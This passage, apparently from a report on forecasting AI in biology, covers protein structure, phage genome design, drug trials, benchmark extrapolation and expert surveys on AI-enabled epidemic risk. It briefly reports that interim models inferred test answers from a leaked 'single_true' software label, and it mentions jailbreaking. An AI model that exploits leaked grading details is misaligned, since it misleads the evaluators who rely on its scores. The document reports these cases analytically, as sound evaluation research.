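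The boldest line came closest, but drawing it meant relying on two points and ignoring more than ten nearly flat years. AlQuraishi also sensibly objected that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event. In early 2019, a forecaster could have defended giving the boldest line a one-in-four chance of being right, but not ruling it out.

Some of the inputs to AlphaFold2 were also visible beforehand. The Protein Data Bank was public, sequence databases were growing exponentially, and CASP provided a score that teams could not inflate. A well-funded team with strong machine-learning skills had just won CASP with the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's advantage to simple ideas and half to engineering, and thought the team had found the ideas because it had the people and computing power to try many alternatives. An important part of AlphaFold2, training one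 network to go all the way from sequence to final shape, was already in print. AlQuraishi had built such a model, but it had not been competitive.

But the archive and the contest had also existed throughout the standstill, so although they made a breakthrough possible and easy to recognise, they did not indicate when it would come. The rising curve and the new team were better evidence on timing. AlQuraishi adds that before a scientific problem is solved, nobody knows whether finding a solution will take a year, a decade or a century. Once AlphaFold2 had shown that a solution existed, many of the remaining cases became engineering problems, whose parts experts can at least list.

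Forecasters then made the opposite mistake. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), 127 people together gave a 90% chance that a company owned by Google's parent would win in 2022. None did, because DeepMind did not enter. One miss at 90% is little evidence about calibration, but it shows that the answer to a question about a contest can depend on a company's plans even when the technology is as good as everyone thinks.

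### Genomes for viruses that infect bacteria

Genome design had no contest and no trend to extrapolate. Evo's developers, at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute, worked with ΦX174, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) whose genome has 11 genes and about 5,400 DNA letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. The team built 285 of the 302 designs already mentioned, and 16 produced viable phages, a success rate of about 5%, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the 16 outcompeted the natural phage in laboratory tests, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

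Stanford's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) makes the results sound better than they were. Most of the designs did not produce a viable phage, but the article describes nearly 300 phages, 16 of them exceptional. It also says the results "exceeded expectations", but without a number fixed beforehand, nobody can check what the expectations were.

The results first appeared in September 2025 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. The main development in 2026 was their publication in the journal *Science* on 6 August, with the same 16 phages. A forecasting question that required peer review would have resolved eleven months later than one that accepted preprints.

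Experts disagreed about how significant the work was. The biologist Jef Boeke called it an "impressive first step", according to The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses*. Some of Teran's interviewees considered genome models revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Kovac (2026), in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, quotes a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who treat the capability as established and ask whether society can build adequate oversight. They want the law to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

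eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a post by a pseudonymous writer with some academic background in phages, argues that the model largely reproduced a genome it had seen many times. The comparison is with a language model that receives extra training on many copies of a famous poem, gets the poem's opening line as a prompt, and produces something very close to the original. This goes a bit far, since some of the phages beat the natural one and overcame resistance to it. But Brian Hie, who led the research, also told Stanford that one of the biggest open questions is how to get greater genetic novelty.

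Hie's group is now considering small bacterial genomes, the subject of the example forecast about an AI-designed bacterium by 2030. The smallest genome known to support a cell that grows by itself in the laboratory has about 470 genes. If each gene in a design worked or failed independently, a 5% success rate with 11 genes would mean that each gene works about 76% of the time. To get the same success rate with 470 genes, each would have to work about 99.4% of the time. Genes are not independent, and staying close to a natural genome makes success much easier, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of how much harder a bacterial genome is to design. Still, one success with a tiny genome is weak evidence that an AI-designed bacterium will follow soon.

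### Virtual cells and the average response

Virtual cells have progressed more slowly. Researchers hoped that models could learn how cells work from large collections of measurements, as language models had learned from text. One public collection covers more than 150 million cells. In an early success, researchers used Geneformer, a 2023 model, to simulate deleting genes and found possible drug targets for a heart muscle disease. Experiments later supported those targets.

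Predicting the effects of genetic changes in general is a harder test. Researchers switch off a gene in some cells and measure how active the other genes become. The measurement destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell before and after, and a model has to learn from separate groups of treated and untreated cells. The simplest alternative to such a model is to predict the average response in the training data every time, whichever gene the researchers switched off.

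Predicting the average response for every gene is crude but hard to beat. If 80% of the variation after a genetic change were a general stress response that appears whichever gene is changed, the average would capture that 80% without any information about the particular gene. Biologists care about the other 20%, which is specific to the gene, but a model that also learned half of it would score only 90%.

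Cai and colleagues describe similar results for other tasks. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, rivalled a model called scBERT on the task where its developers had reported success. In a comparison of 23 methods for combining different kinds of cell data, large models were not consistently better than the others. Another study suggests that part of what such models learn was already available in written descriptions of genes.

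Several models beat the simple methods under the fairer scoring described earlier, so virtual cells are late rather than a failure. Some of the delay was foreseeable in 2023, because anyone could have computed an average response and asked for the models to be compared with it. The training data also came mostly from cells that nobody had deliberately altered.

### Protein language models

Protein language models learn by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. Researchers can then use a model's probabilities to predict the effects of mutations, because a mutation the model gives a low probability is more likely to disrupt the protein. Many people expected these predictions to keep improving as the models got larger.

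On ProteinGym, a benchmark built from more than 200 sets of laboratory measurements, Cai and colleagues report that the models' predictions consistently correlated with the measured effects, but only moderately, and that no model was best for all proteins. Larger models have not been consistently better, possibly because practical tasks often draw on features that a model learns early in training, so further training adds little. Simple methods were also competitive in designing proteins with many mutations at once. Among 614 designed proteins tested in the laboratory, the models' confidence scores were poor predictors of which ones worked.

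The models have still been useful. ProGen generated artificial versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacterial cell walls, and some of them worked. Researchers used other models to find antibodies that bound their targets better. NTI's experts saw similar steady gains across protein design in early 2026, which they regarded as a period of refinement. For example, a new version of the design tool RFdiffusion ran about ten times as fast as the old one.

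### AI-discovered drugs

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma announced the first trial in people of a molecule designed with AI to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said they had found it in under a year instead of the usual four and a half years. The molecule did not meet the trial's goals, and the companies dropped it.

Later candidates have done better on average. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the usual rate. AI seems to help chemists make molecules with good drug-like properties, but there is little sign so far that it helps them choose the right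 biological target.

The results since then have also been mixed. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib appeared to improve lung function in people with a lung-scarring disease, while patients on placebo got slightly worse. The same year, Recursion abandoned its drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

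By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a new molecule designed by AI, though this depends on what counts as AI design. BenevolentAI used its software in early 2020 to suggest baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, and US regulators approved that use in 2022. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in two late-stage trials in 2025. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so forecasters could disagree about whether AI designed it.

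Much of this was predictable from industry statistics. According to a 2021 analysis by the trade group BIO, drugs took about ten years on average to go from their first trial in people to approval, and about 8% of those that entered trials were approved. Raising the phase I success rate from BIO's 52% to 21 in 24 (88%), with later stages unchanged, would raise the overall rate only to about 13%. Faster design also doesn't shorten the trials. The lack of approvals is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of approval within five years, but only weak evidence against AI's usefulness in drug development.

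### A small reference class

Predicting how gene activity differs between people is another slow case. Enformer, from 2021, has trouble with this, and a 2026 preprint that Cai and colleagues cite reports that two newer models, AlphaGenome and Borzoi, do too. The table shows whether AI did what its supporters hoped in each case within five years of the first serious attempt. The starting dates are judgement calls.

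| Hope | Start | Within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the detailed shape of single proteins | 2016 | Yes (2020) |
| Generate new proteins that work | 2020 | Yes (2023) |
| Generate a phage genome that works | 2024 | Yes (2025) |
| Predict mutation effects consistently better with larger models | 2021 | No |
| Predict differences in gene activity between people | 2021 | No |
| Win approval for a newly designed drug | 2020 | No |
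| Reliably beat simple methods at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes | 2023 | Not yet |

To turn such a list into a probability, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession. With s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short list never gives 0% or 100%. The result depends heavily on which cases the forecaster includes.

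| Cases | Successes | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| The three successes that people remember | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| All cases except virtual cells | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| All cases, with virtual cells as a failure | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Only cases about viruses, cells or patients | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| The same four, if the phages were not novel enough | 0 of 4 | 17% |

Counting virtual cells as a failure is a little unfair, because their five years are not over. The arrival model from the previous section avoids this by dividing the number of successes by the total years of waiting. The seven cases add up to about 27 years, counting the drugs only to the end of 2025, which gives a hazard rate of 0.11 a year and a five-year chance of 43%. But these figures depend on the start dates chosen. Counting the wait for protein structure from the first CASP in 1994 lowers the five-year chance to 26%.

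The four cases about viruses, cells or patients seem the most relevant to the AI-designed bacterium. Their estimates of 17% and 33% cover five years, but only about three remain before 2030. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the estimates for three years are about 10% and 22%. The 15% in the earlier example falls within that range, before adjusting for faster AI research or for a genome with about forty times as many genes as a phage's. Seven cases that share many of the same methods and databases cannot support a more precise estimate.

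### Failures that nobody wrote up

The list also has a selection bias, because a working phage makes the news while a model that never did anything useful may never be published. Suppose that 20 projects start and 5 succeed. If all 5 successes and a third of the 15 failures become public, an outsider sees ten projects, half of them successful, although only a quarter of all the projects succeeded. Adding five unreported failures to the seven cases above would lower the starting probability from 44% to 29%.

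Some records are less biased toward successes than others. CASP scores every entry, including the bad ones. Drug companies generally have to register their trials, so failures in patients are hard to hide, though outsiders may never hear about molecules a company dropped earlier. For most other biodesign tools, the first evidence usually comes from the developers. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders ran many of the comparisons between these tools and simple methods, sometimes years after the original claims. Forecasters who count new tools as successes in their first year will therefore have to revise some of those judgments later.

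## Extrapolating benchmark scores

After the 2018 protein structure contest, the most optimistic linear extrapolation of the scores came closer to the 2020 result than AlQuraishi's forecast did. Forecasters can extend the trend on any benchmark where scores have started to rise. *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, did this for software, mathematics and molecular biology. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, although Epoch states that the conclusions are its own.

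Epoch starts its forecast with the computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It finds no compelling reason for this growth to stop before 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much computing power as those of 2025. Once scores on a task rise above chance, they tend to improve fairly predictably as models grow. If computing power grows steadily, a forecaster can plot scores over time and extend the curve.

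### Fitting the curve

Epoch's method has five steps:

1. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to real research, and collect scores from leaderboards and developers' announcements.
2. Keep only the scores that were plausibly the best at the time.
3. Rescale the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1.
4. Fit a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, to the rescaled scores over time.
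5. Draw a band around the curve to show the 90% prediction interval.

Rescaling allows for lucky guesses. If guessing gives a score of c, a raw score r becomes

s = (r − c) / (1 − c)

On a test with four possible answers per question, guessing gives 25%, so raw scores of 40% and 55% become 20% and 40%. The sigmoid is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. The curve rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the top.

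The arithmetic is easier with log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which turn the sigmoid into a straight line with slope k. Suppose the best rescaled score on a test is 20% one year and 40% the next. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to −0.41, so k is 0.98 a year. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.79 above the second score's. At 0.98 a year, the best score would reach 80% about 1.8 years after the second score.

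If the true slope is 30% higher, the score reaches 80% after 1.4 years, and if it is 30% lower, after 2.6 years. The delay from a lower slope is therefore twice as long as the time saved by an equally higher one. Progress also slows over the last few points, so this curve takes 3.4 years to reach 95%, whereas a straight line through the same two scores would reach 100% in three.

Two scores always fit a sigmoid exactly, so they cannot show how far later scores might deviate from it. With more scores, Epoch calculates the band from their scatter around the curve and from the uncertainty about k and m. If the assumptions hold, a new record should fall inside the band nine times out of ten. Epoch cautions that the total uncertainty is larger, partly because the calculation is based on an S-shaped curve.

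Extrapolating by date also uses time as a proxy for everything that drives progress. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the 1.8 years in the example would shrink to 0.9. The date is a poorer guide for biodesign tools, since Epoch itself considers specialist data a likely bottleneck for predicting molecules.

### The forecasts for biology

| Task | Progress by September 2025 | Epoch's forecast |
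|---|---|---|
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein (PoseBusters-v2) | Clear | Solved in the next few years |
| Answer open-ended questions about laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Steady | Solved by 2030 |
| Predict how arbitrary pairs of proteins interact | Significant, but with many false positives | Later, with a highly uncertain date |
| Analyse biological data from start to finish (BixBench) | Not yet clear | No date |

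PoseBusters-v2 measures docking, which matters because most drugs are small molecules that attach to proteins. Epoch used only blind results, where the model had to find both the right pocket on the protein and the molecule's position in it. ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Each question describes a common published procedure with a serious mistake in it, gives the failed result, and asks for a fix. The original was multiple-choice, but Epoch extrapolated scores on a harder version with free-text answers.

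In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI expects early research to speed up well before medicine changes. It expects that by 2030 researchers will need less time to find and investigate a new drug target. A summary of the report predicts that AI assistants will eventually raise scientists' productivity within tasks by 10% to 20%. Epoch based this figure on programming, where six of seven studies found gains of 20% to 70% and the seventh found a slowdown of about 20%.

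AI should barely change drug approvals by 2030. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so one approved at the end of 2030 probably entered trials around the time ChatGPT came out. Epoch therefore expects few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. This forecast is based on the length of trials rather than on benchmark scores.

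### The forecasts a year later

BixBench scores rose much sooner than early results suggested. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists a score of 80.5% for GPT-5.5 on its *BixBench Leaderboard*. OpenAI released that model less than a year after Epoch's report. Epoch had declined to give a date rather than predicting slow progress. But a reader who took the lack of a trend to mean the capability was far off would have been badly wrong.

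ProtocolQA may be on schedule to be solved by the end of 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, gives a score of 41% on the open-ended version. OpenAI compares this with 54%, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs. If "solved" means 90%, the log-odds have to rise by about 0.59 a year to meet the deadline, well below the 0.98 in the invented example. At that rate, the best score in September 2027 would be about 56%, and a score nearer 45% would put the forecast behind schedule. The 2026 score alone doesn't show how fast scores are rising, so for now the forecast is plausible but unconfirmed.

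Epoch's caution about protein interactions still looks right. OpenAI gave its models sets of five proteins designed to bind the same target, only one of which did. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely binders, so its ratings could not identify the right one. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that four models scored between 0% and 7.6% with four attempts at each problem, and Astra later scored 0%. Someone who knew that exactly one protein binds would be right 20% of the time with a single random guess. The results give no sign of an early solution, but they do not show how often specialised tools fail on ordinary pairs, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases and tested language models.

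The docking forecast is hard to evaluate because it doesn't say when "the next few years" end or what score would count as "solved". The period it covers has not yet ended on any reasonable reading.

The drug forecast is on track, since no regulator had approved a new AI-designed molecule by the end of 2025. But Epoch concedes that AI-enabled drugs arguably already exist if "AI" includes older methods. Checking the predicted speed-up in early research would require data on how long projects take, which no benchmark provides.

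### Before the curve begins

Extrapolating scores requires a benchmark, and Epoch found none that fully covers open-ended research, in which a scientist proposes hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. For such research, forecasters using this method can say only that demonstrations have become more impressive.

Even when a test exists, early progress is hard to detect. In log-odds, a rise from 1% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 80%. But on a test of 100 questions, it is only three more correct answers, which could be luck. A capability can therefore improve substantially while the scores still look flat, as may have happened with BixBench.

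### Benchmarks that developers replace

Once models do well on a test, researchers tend to write a harder one. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA. Models had nearly saturated parts of LAB-Bench, scoring so near the ceiling that those parts no longer separated them, and had overtaken human experts on others.

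The new collection has more than 1,900 tasks, which resemble real work more closely than those in LAB-Bench and require free-text answers instead of multiple choice. In LAB-Bench, a model received a figure from a scientific paper and answered a question about it. In the hardest version of the new test, the model has to find the paper first, and scores drop considerably. The protocol questions use longer procedures, some of them unpublished. Overall, Laurent and colleagues found that models' accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on LAB-Bench. A forecaster who joined the two sets of scores into one series would wrongly conclude that models had become less capable.

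BixBench has changed too. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) consists of 20 tasks, each on the scale of a published study, and a program compares 138 of the model's outputs with the original results. GPT-5.5, which scored 80.5% on the first BixBench, scored 43.1% on BixBench3. The best score by mid-October 2026 was 52.3%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At the pace of the invented example, rising from 43% to 80% would take about 1.7 years.

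The small number of tasks also makes individual record scores unreliable. A model that does 20 points better on one of the 20 tasks raises its average by one point, and only about two points separate the top three models. Claude Opus 5 scored 40.6%, below the 46.0% of the older Opus 4.8. Epoch's method would discard the lower score but still keep a high score that was due to luck.

Genetics is following the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a version of the GeneBench test with harder and more realistic analyses. Replacing tests helps developers tell their current models apart, but it leaves forecasters with several short series of scores instead of one long one. CASP avoided this problem by keeping the same task for decades and changing only the proteins.

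### Scores that are not comparable

Two scores on the same benchmark can differ because testers count refusals differently. Recent models refuse some biology questions on safety grounds. In its adjusted scores, OpenAI counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and refuses 20. Its raw score is 40%, SecureBio's method gives 50%, and OpenAI's gives 60%. On the invented curve, the gap between 40% and 60% corresponds to ten months.

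Refusals can determine whether a model reaches the expert benchmark. On OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, where that benchmark is 80%, Astra scored 63% before the adjustment for refusals and 90% after it. SecureBio reports that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. As developers add safety training, raw scores may fall even if the models' underlying ability grows.

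Differences in how a benchmark is run can also distort the trend. ReproBAIT is a SecureBio test in which agents try to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that describe them. In July, OpenAI reported a score of 85% for a version of GPT-5.6 without the usual safety training. In September, it reported 83% for a similar version of Astra, and 69% for GPT-5.6 on the same six tasks that Astra attempted. Astra therefore gained 14 points on the same tasks, although comparing the scores in each model's own launch document would suggest that progress had stalled.

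Access to software can also change a score. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code raised scores substantially on several kinds of task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored artificially low on questions that came with DNA files, because its interface did not accept the right file types.

Outsiders often lack the details needed to spot such differences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about their tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any single test, and the one on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

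### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some benchmark questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, so even a perfect model could not score 100%. Epoch fits its curves as if 100% were possible and expects this to make little difference, because most of the scores it uses are well below the ceiling. That is true for the middle of the curve, but the dates people quote are those at which a benchmark is "solved", and these are the most sensitive to the ceiling. If 10% of the questions are faulty, so that the ceiling is 90%, the date at which the invented curve reaches 60% moves by less than a month, but the date for 80% moves from 1.8 years to 2.2. If 15% are faulty, the date for 80% moves to 2.7 years.

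A test may stop being useful well before scores reach 100%. TroubleshootingBench is an OpenAI set of 156 questions about 52 unpublished laboratory procedures. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI thinks the test may already be approaching saturation. Ambiguous questions may be the reason. Astra beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 36%, but it fell short of the expert score on ProtocolQA. Whether Astra could troubleshoot better than a good scientist therefore depended on the test used, even within the same month.

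Some benchmarks use predictions as the answer key. In an OpenAI test of DNA design, for example, another AI model estimated how well each design would work. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because it would become hard to tell whether a model was getting better at biology or copying the grading model's errors.

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. It tends to make the curve too steep, because newer models have had more opportunity to memorise an older test. If 5 of the 40 points in the second invented score came from memorised answers, the real score was 35%, and reaching 80% would take 2.6 years instead of 1.8.

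Unpublished questions reduce this risk, but information can also leak through the test software. In the protein-binding test, OpenAI did not tell the models how many of the five proteins bind, but some interim versions inferred the number from a software label containing the phrase "single_true". This was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring this test as well.

Epoch accepts that models can overfit, or become better at a particular test than at the skill it is meant to measure. It argues that this matters less over several years, because models also overfitted to earlier benchmarks and their real abilities still improved as scores rose. The argument is convincing about the direction of progress but gives less support to a particular date, because the amount of overfitting may change from year to year.

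### From selected cases to arbitrary ones

PoseBusters-v2 contains only molecules that researchers already know bind to the protein in question, so a good docking score doesn't show that a model can predict whether a molecule binds at all. Drug developers usually need to answer that question first. Epoch notes that AI models struggled to do better than chance on this question in a more realistic 2024 test by the company Leash Bio.

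False positives are a large part of the problem for protein interactions. Imagine a model that recognises 90% of the pairs that interact and wrongly flags 1% of those that do not. It would score 94.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Suppose a laboratory applies the model to 100,000 random pairs, of which 100 interact. The model would find 90 of them but also flag 999 pairs that do not interact, so only about one in twelve of its positive results would be correct. The laboratory would benefit most from fewer false positives. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would make nearly half the positive results correct, but it would raise the benchmark score by less than half a point.

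Based on progress in docking, Epoch still considers it plausible that by 2030 the interactions of randomly chosen proteins will be fairly predictable, much as single structures are now. This forecast probably deserves less weight than the ProtocolQA one, because it depends on success on one kind of problem carrying over to another.

### A hard baseline to beat

Despite these problems, a simple trend is hard to improve on. Epoch observes that extrapolation has been a strong baseline over the past decade, and that arguments for an imminent slowdown have often been unconvincing. A trend reflects the combined effect of money, staff, computing power and new ideas, so the forecaster does not have to predict each of them. Extrapolation also leaves less room for wishful thinking, since two people who start from the same scores will get similar dates.

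Forecasters who depart from the trend should be able to name a cause and estimate its size. AlQuraishi named a sensible cause after the 2018 CASP protein contest, but adjusting for it made the forecast worse. This is only one case, and a forecaster could also have fitted a flat trend to the earlier CASP scores. A fairer test would compare experts' adjusted forecasts with the unadjusted curve on dozens of benchmarks, after the forecasters had fixed a rule for choosing the curve.

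The errors are also tolerable for many purposes. A wrong slope, faulty questions, memorised answers or a doubling of the pace of research each moved the date in the invented example by no more than about a year. An error of that size matters little to a funder deciding whether a capability belongs in a plan for 2028 or 2035.

Epoch presents its forecasts as a minimum, because unexpected breakthroughs and progress on tasks without benchmarks can only add to the capabilities it predicts. The sudden rise in BixBench scores is consistent with that view. However, the forecasts are a minimum only if the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and Epoch acknowledges that unrepresentative benchmarks would make its forecasts too aggressive.

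Past scores can also be a reason to expect less progress. OpenAI's DNA design test measured how often a model's design beat that of a simple, freely available program. GPT-5.4 won 12.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 13.8%, GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 13.7% and Astra 11.3%. The win rate rose and then fell, and the newest model did worse than the oldest. A forecast that design skill would keep rising with general ability would have been too optimistic, while a forecast that the win rate would stay at 12.8% would have been off by less than four points each time. OpenAI has retired the test, so there are no later scores to check either forecast against.

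## Surveys of experts and superforecasters

Extrapolation requires a series of scores, which many questions about AI in biology lack. No benchmark measures how much a new model changes the risk of an epidemic, or what share of new medicines will owe their discovery to AI. Forecasters can instead survey people who know the field, people with a good forecasting record, or both. Sarma and colleagues list the usual weaknesses of such surveys. The wording of a question can sway the answers, participants may be unrepresentative, and they may stay too close to a number they have already seen or thought of (anchoring).

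### Forecasting the risk of an epidemic

Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters answered questions about language models and biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the survey as the largest study yet of expert views on the subject. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

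Some questions asked when language models would reach set levels of performance. Others asked for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants gave this chance with no assumption about AI, and again for thirteen scenarios, each of which supposed that an evaluation in early 2026 had shown a particular capability. These are some of the experts' median answers:

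| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They include measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) and a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

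Superforecasters reacted much less to the written test. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 blog post that draws on the study, gives their medians as 0.38% with no assumption and 0.7% if AI matched the virologists. But when a scenario combined three demanding results, their median rose to 3%, higher than the experts' 2.3%.

The experts' median is slightly lower for a trial in which half of non-experts manage to make a virus than for a good score on a written test, although the trial would seem far stronger evidence of danger. With only 46 experts, the difference may be noise. Or respondents may have taken any striking result as a sign of powerful AI in general and paid less attention to what the result itself would show.

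Nobody will be able to check these risk estimates soon, because even at 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic would take 46 years to reach 50%. The forecasts of when models would pass certain tests are much easier to check, and one of them turned out to be wrong almost immediately.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The written test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It measures practical knowledge relevant to risk, but a high score does not show that a model could guide someone through the misuse of biology from start to finish.

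That report describes a version with 279 questions, of which 172 require images, and gives results only for the remaining 107. Experts scored 21.1% on this text-only part. On the full test, virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. The human scores are probably low because the questions test knowledge that people pick up at the bench, which differs from one laboratory to the next.

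The survey's threshold was a team's score, which was higher than the average virologist's because a team can pool what its members know. The institute worked with SecureBio to establish a human score, and compared o3 with the best of five teams of virologists.

Using the best score among several teams sets a still higher threshold. If team scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. For example, if teams average 35% with a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of five would score about 42% and the best of twenty about 46%. The score implied by a phrase like "a top team" therefore depends on how many teams took the test.

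The institute made this comparison after the survey because the experts had linked the threshold to a fivefold rise in risk, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median respondent expected models to reach the threshold after 2030, but o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

This was surprising under the simple arrival model. An event with a constant hazard rate and an even chance of happening within six years has about a 3% chance of happening in the first three months. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but the institute thinks that models had probably also reached a second threshold, for long written answers about biological threats. Most of the experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

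### Why the forecasts were so late

Many of the experts may not have known how good current models were, and the institute concludes that experts underestimate present capabilities. But the sample included people who had attended workshops on this subject, and the superforecasters, who were not biologists, predicted dates that were too late as well. General familiarity with AI seems to matter less than one might expect. In the institute's later, larger panel, computer scientists and people in the AI industry made similar forecasts to economists and policy researchers.

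Respondents more plausibly lacked a recent score on this test. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each. On the text-only part of the VCT, the best score rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, when o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. The virologists averaged 21%, so the best score rose from roughly 10% to about 42%. If it rose smoothly, it would have passed the virologists' average around the beginning of 2024 and reached 35% to 39% during the survey.

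This reconstruction is rough because real scores jump when a company releases a new model. It still suggests that the threshold was much closer than it sounded, and that models probably needed to gain only a few points when respondents were predicting a wait of more than five years. o3 matched the best team and scored 43.8% overall, so if the teams answered a typical selection of questions, the best one got fewer than half of them right. Someone who hears "as good as a top team of virologists" may imagine a much higher score, such as 80% or 90%.

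Respondents may also have been thinking of the difficulty of laboratory work. Troubleshooting an experiment sounds like bench work, and the survey asked about the written test alongside trials in which non-experts would handle biological materials. Experts who forecast all of these results for the 2030s may not have distinguished between knowing how to do a procedure and being able to carry it out.

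There is some evidence against this idea. If forecasters generally let the difficulty of hands-on work dominate their thinking, they should also have expected language models to help novices little in the laboratory. But most forecasters expected more help than Active Site's trial found, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They made those forecasts later in 2025, though, when news of the virology scores may have led them to overestimate the models instead.

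The wording could have contributed too. Asking how a hypothetical capability would change the risk in 2028 implies that the capability does not exist yet. Respondents also had to predict both the models' future score and the score of teams that had not yet taken the test. An experiment could separate these causes by telling half the respondents the latest scores of models and people before they answer. If that half gave much earlier dates, missing information would be the main problem.

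Of the four explanations, that the threshold was already close has the most direct support, because it is based on test scores rather than guesses about what respondents were thinking. But it also requires that respondents lacked information, since anyone who knew both scores would have seen how small the gap was.

Telling people the latest score is not always enough to make their forecasts accurate. In a spring 2026 survey, the institute told its panel that the best AI system could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and asked what the figure would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which runs the measurement, reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

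### Does the early result raise the risk?

The experts' answers are weaker evidence of a higher risk today than they appear. Taken literally, the answers imply that the annual risk is now five times as high as the experts thought, because they estimated 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which it did well before the date in the scenario.

A forecaster's overall estimate has to be an average of the estimates with and without the capability. If p is the chance that models reach the threshold in time, then

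overall risk = p × (risk with it) + (1 − p) × (risk without it)

With an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% with the capability, p cannot be more than 20%, even if the risk without it is zero. If the risk without it is 0.2%, p is about 8%. So an expert who gave both median answers must have considered an early result unlikely. (The medians of a group need not come from the same person, so this is an illustration rather than a finding about the 46.)

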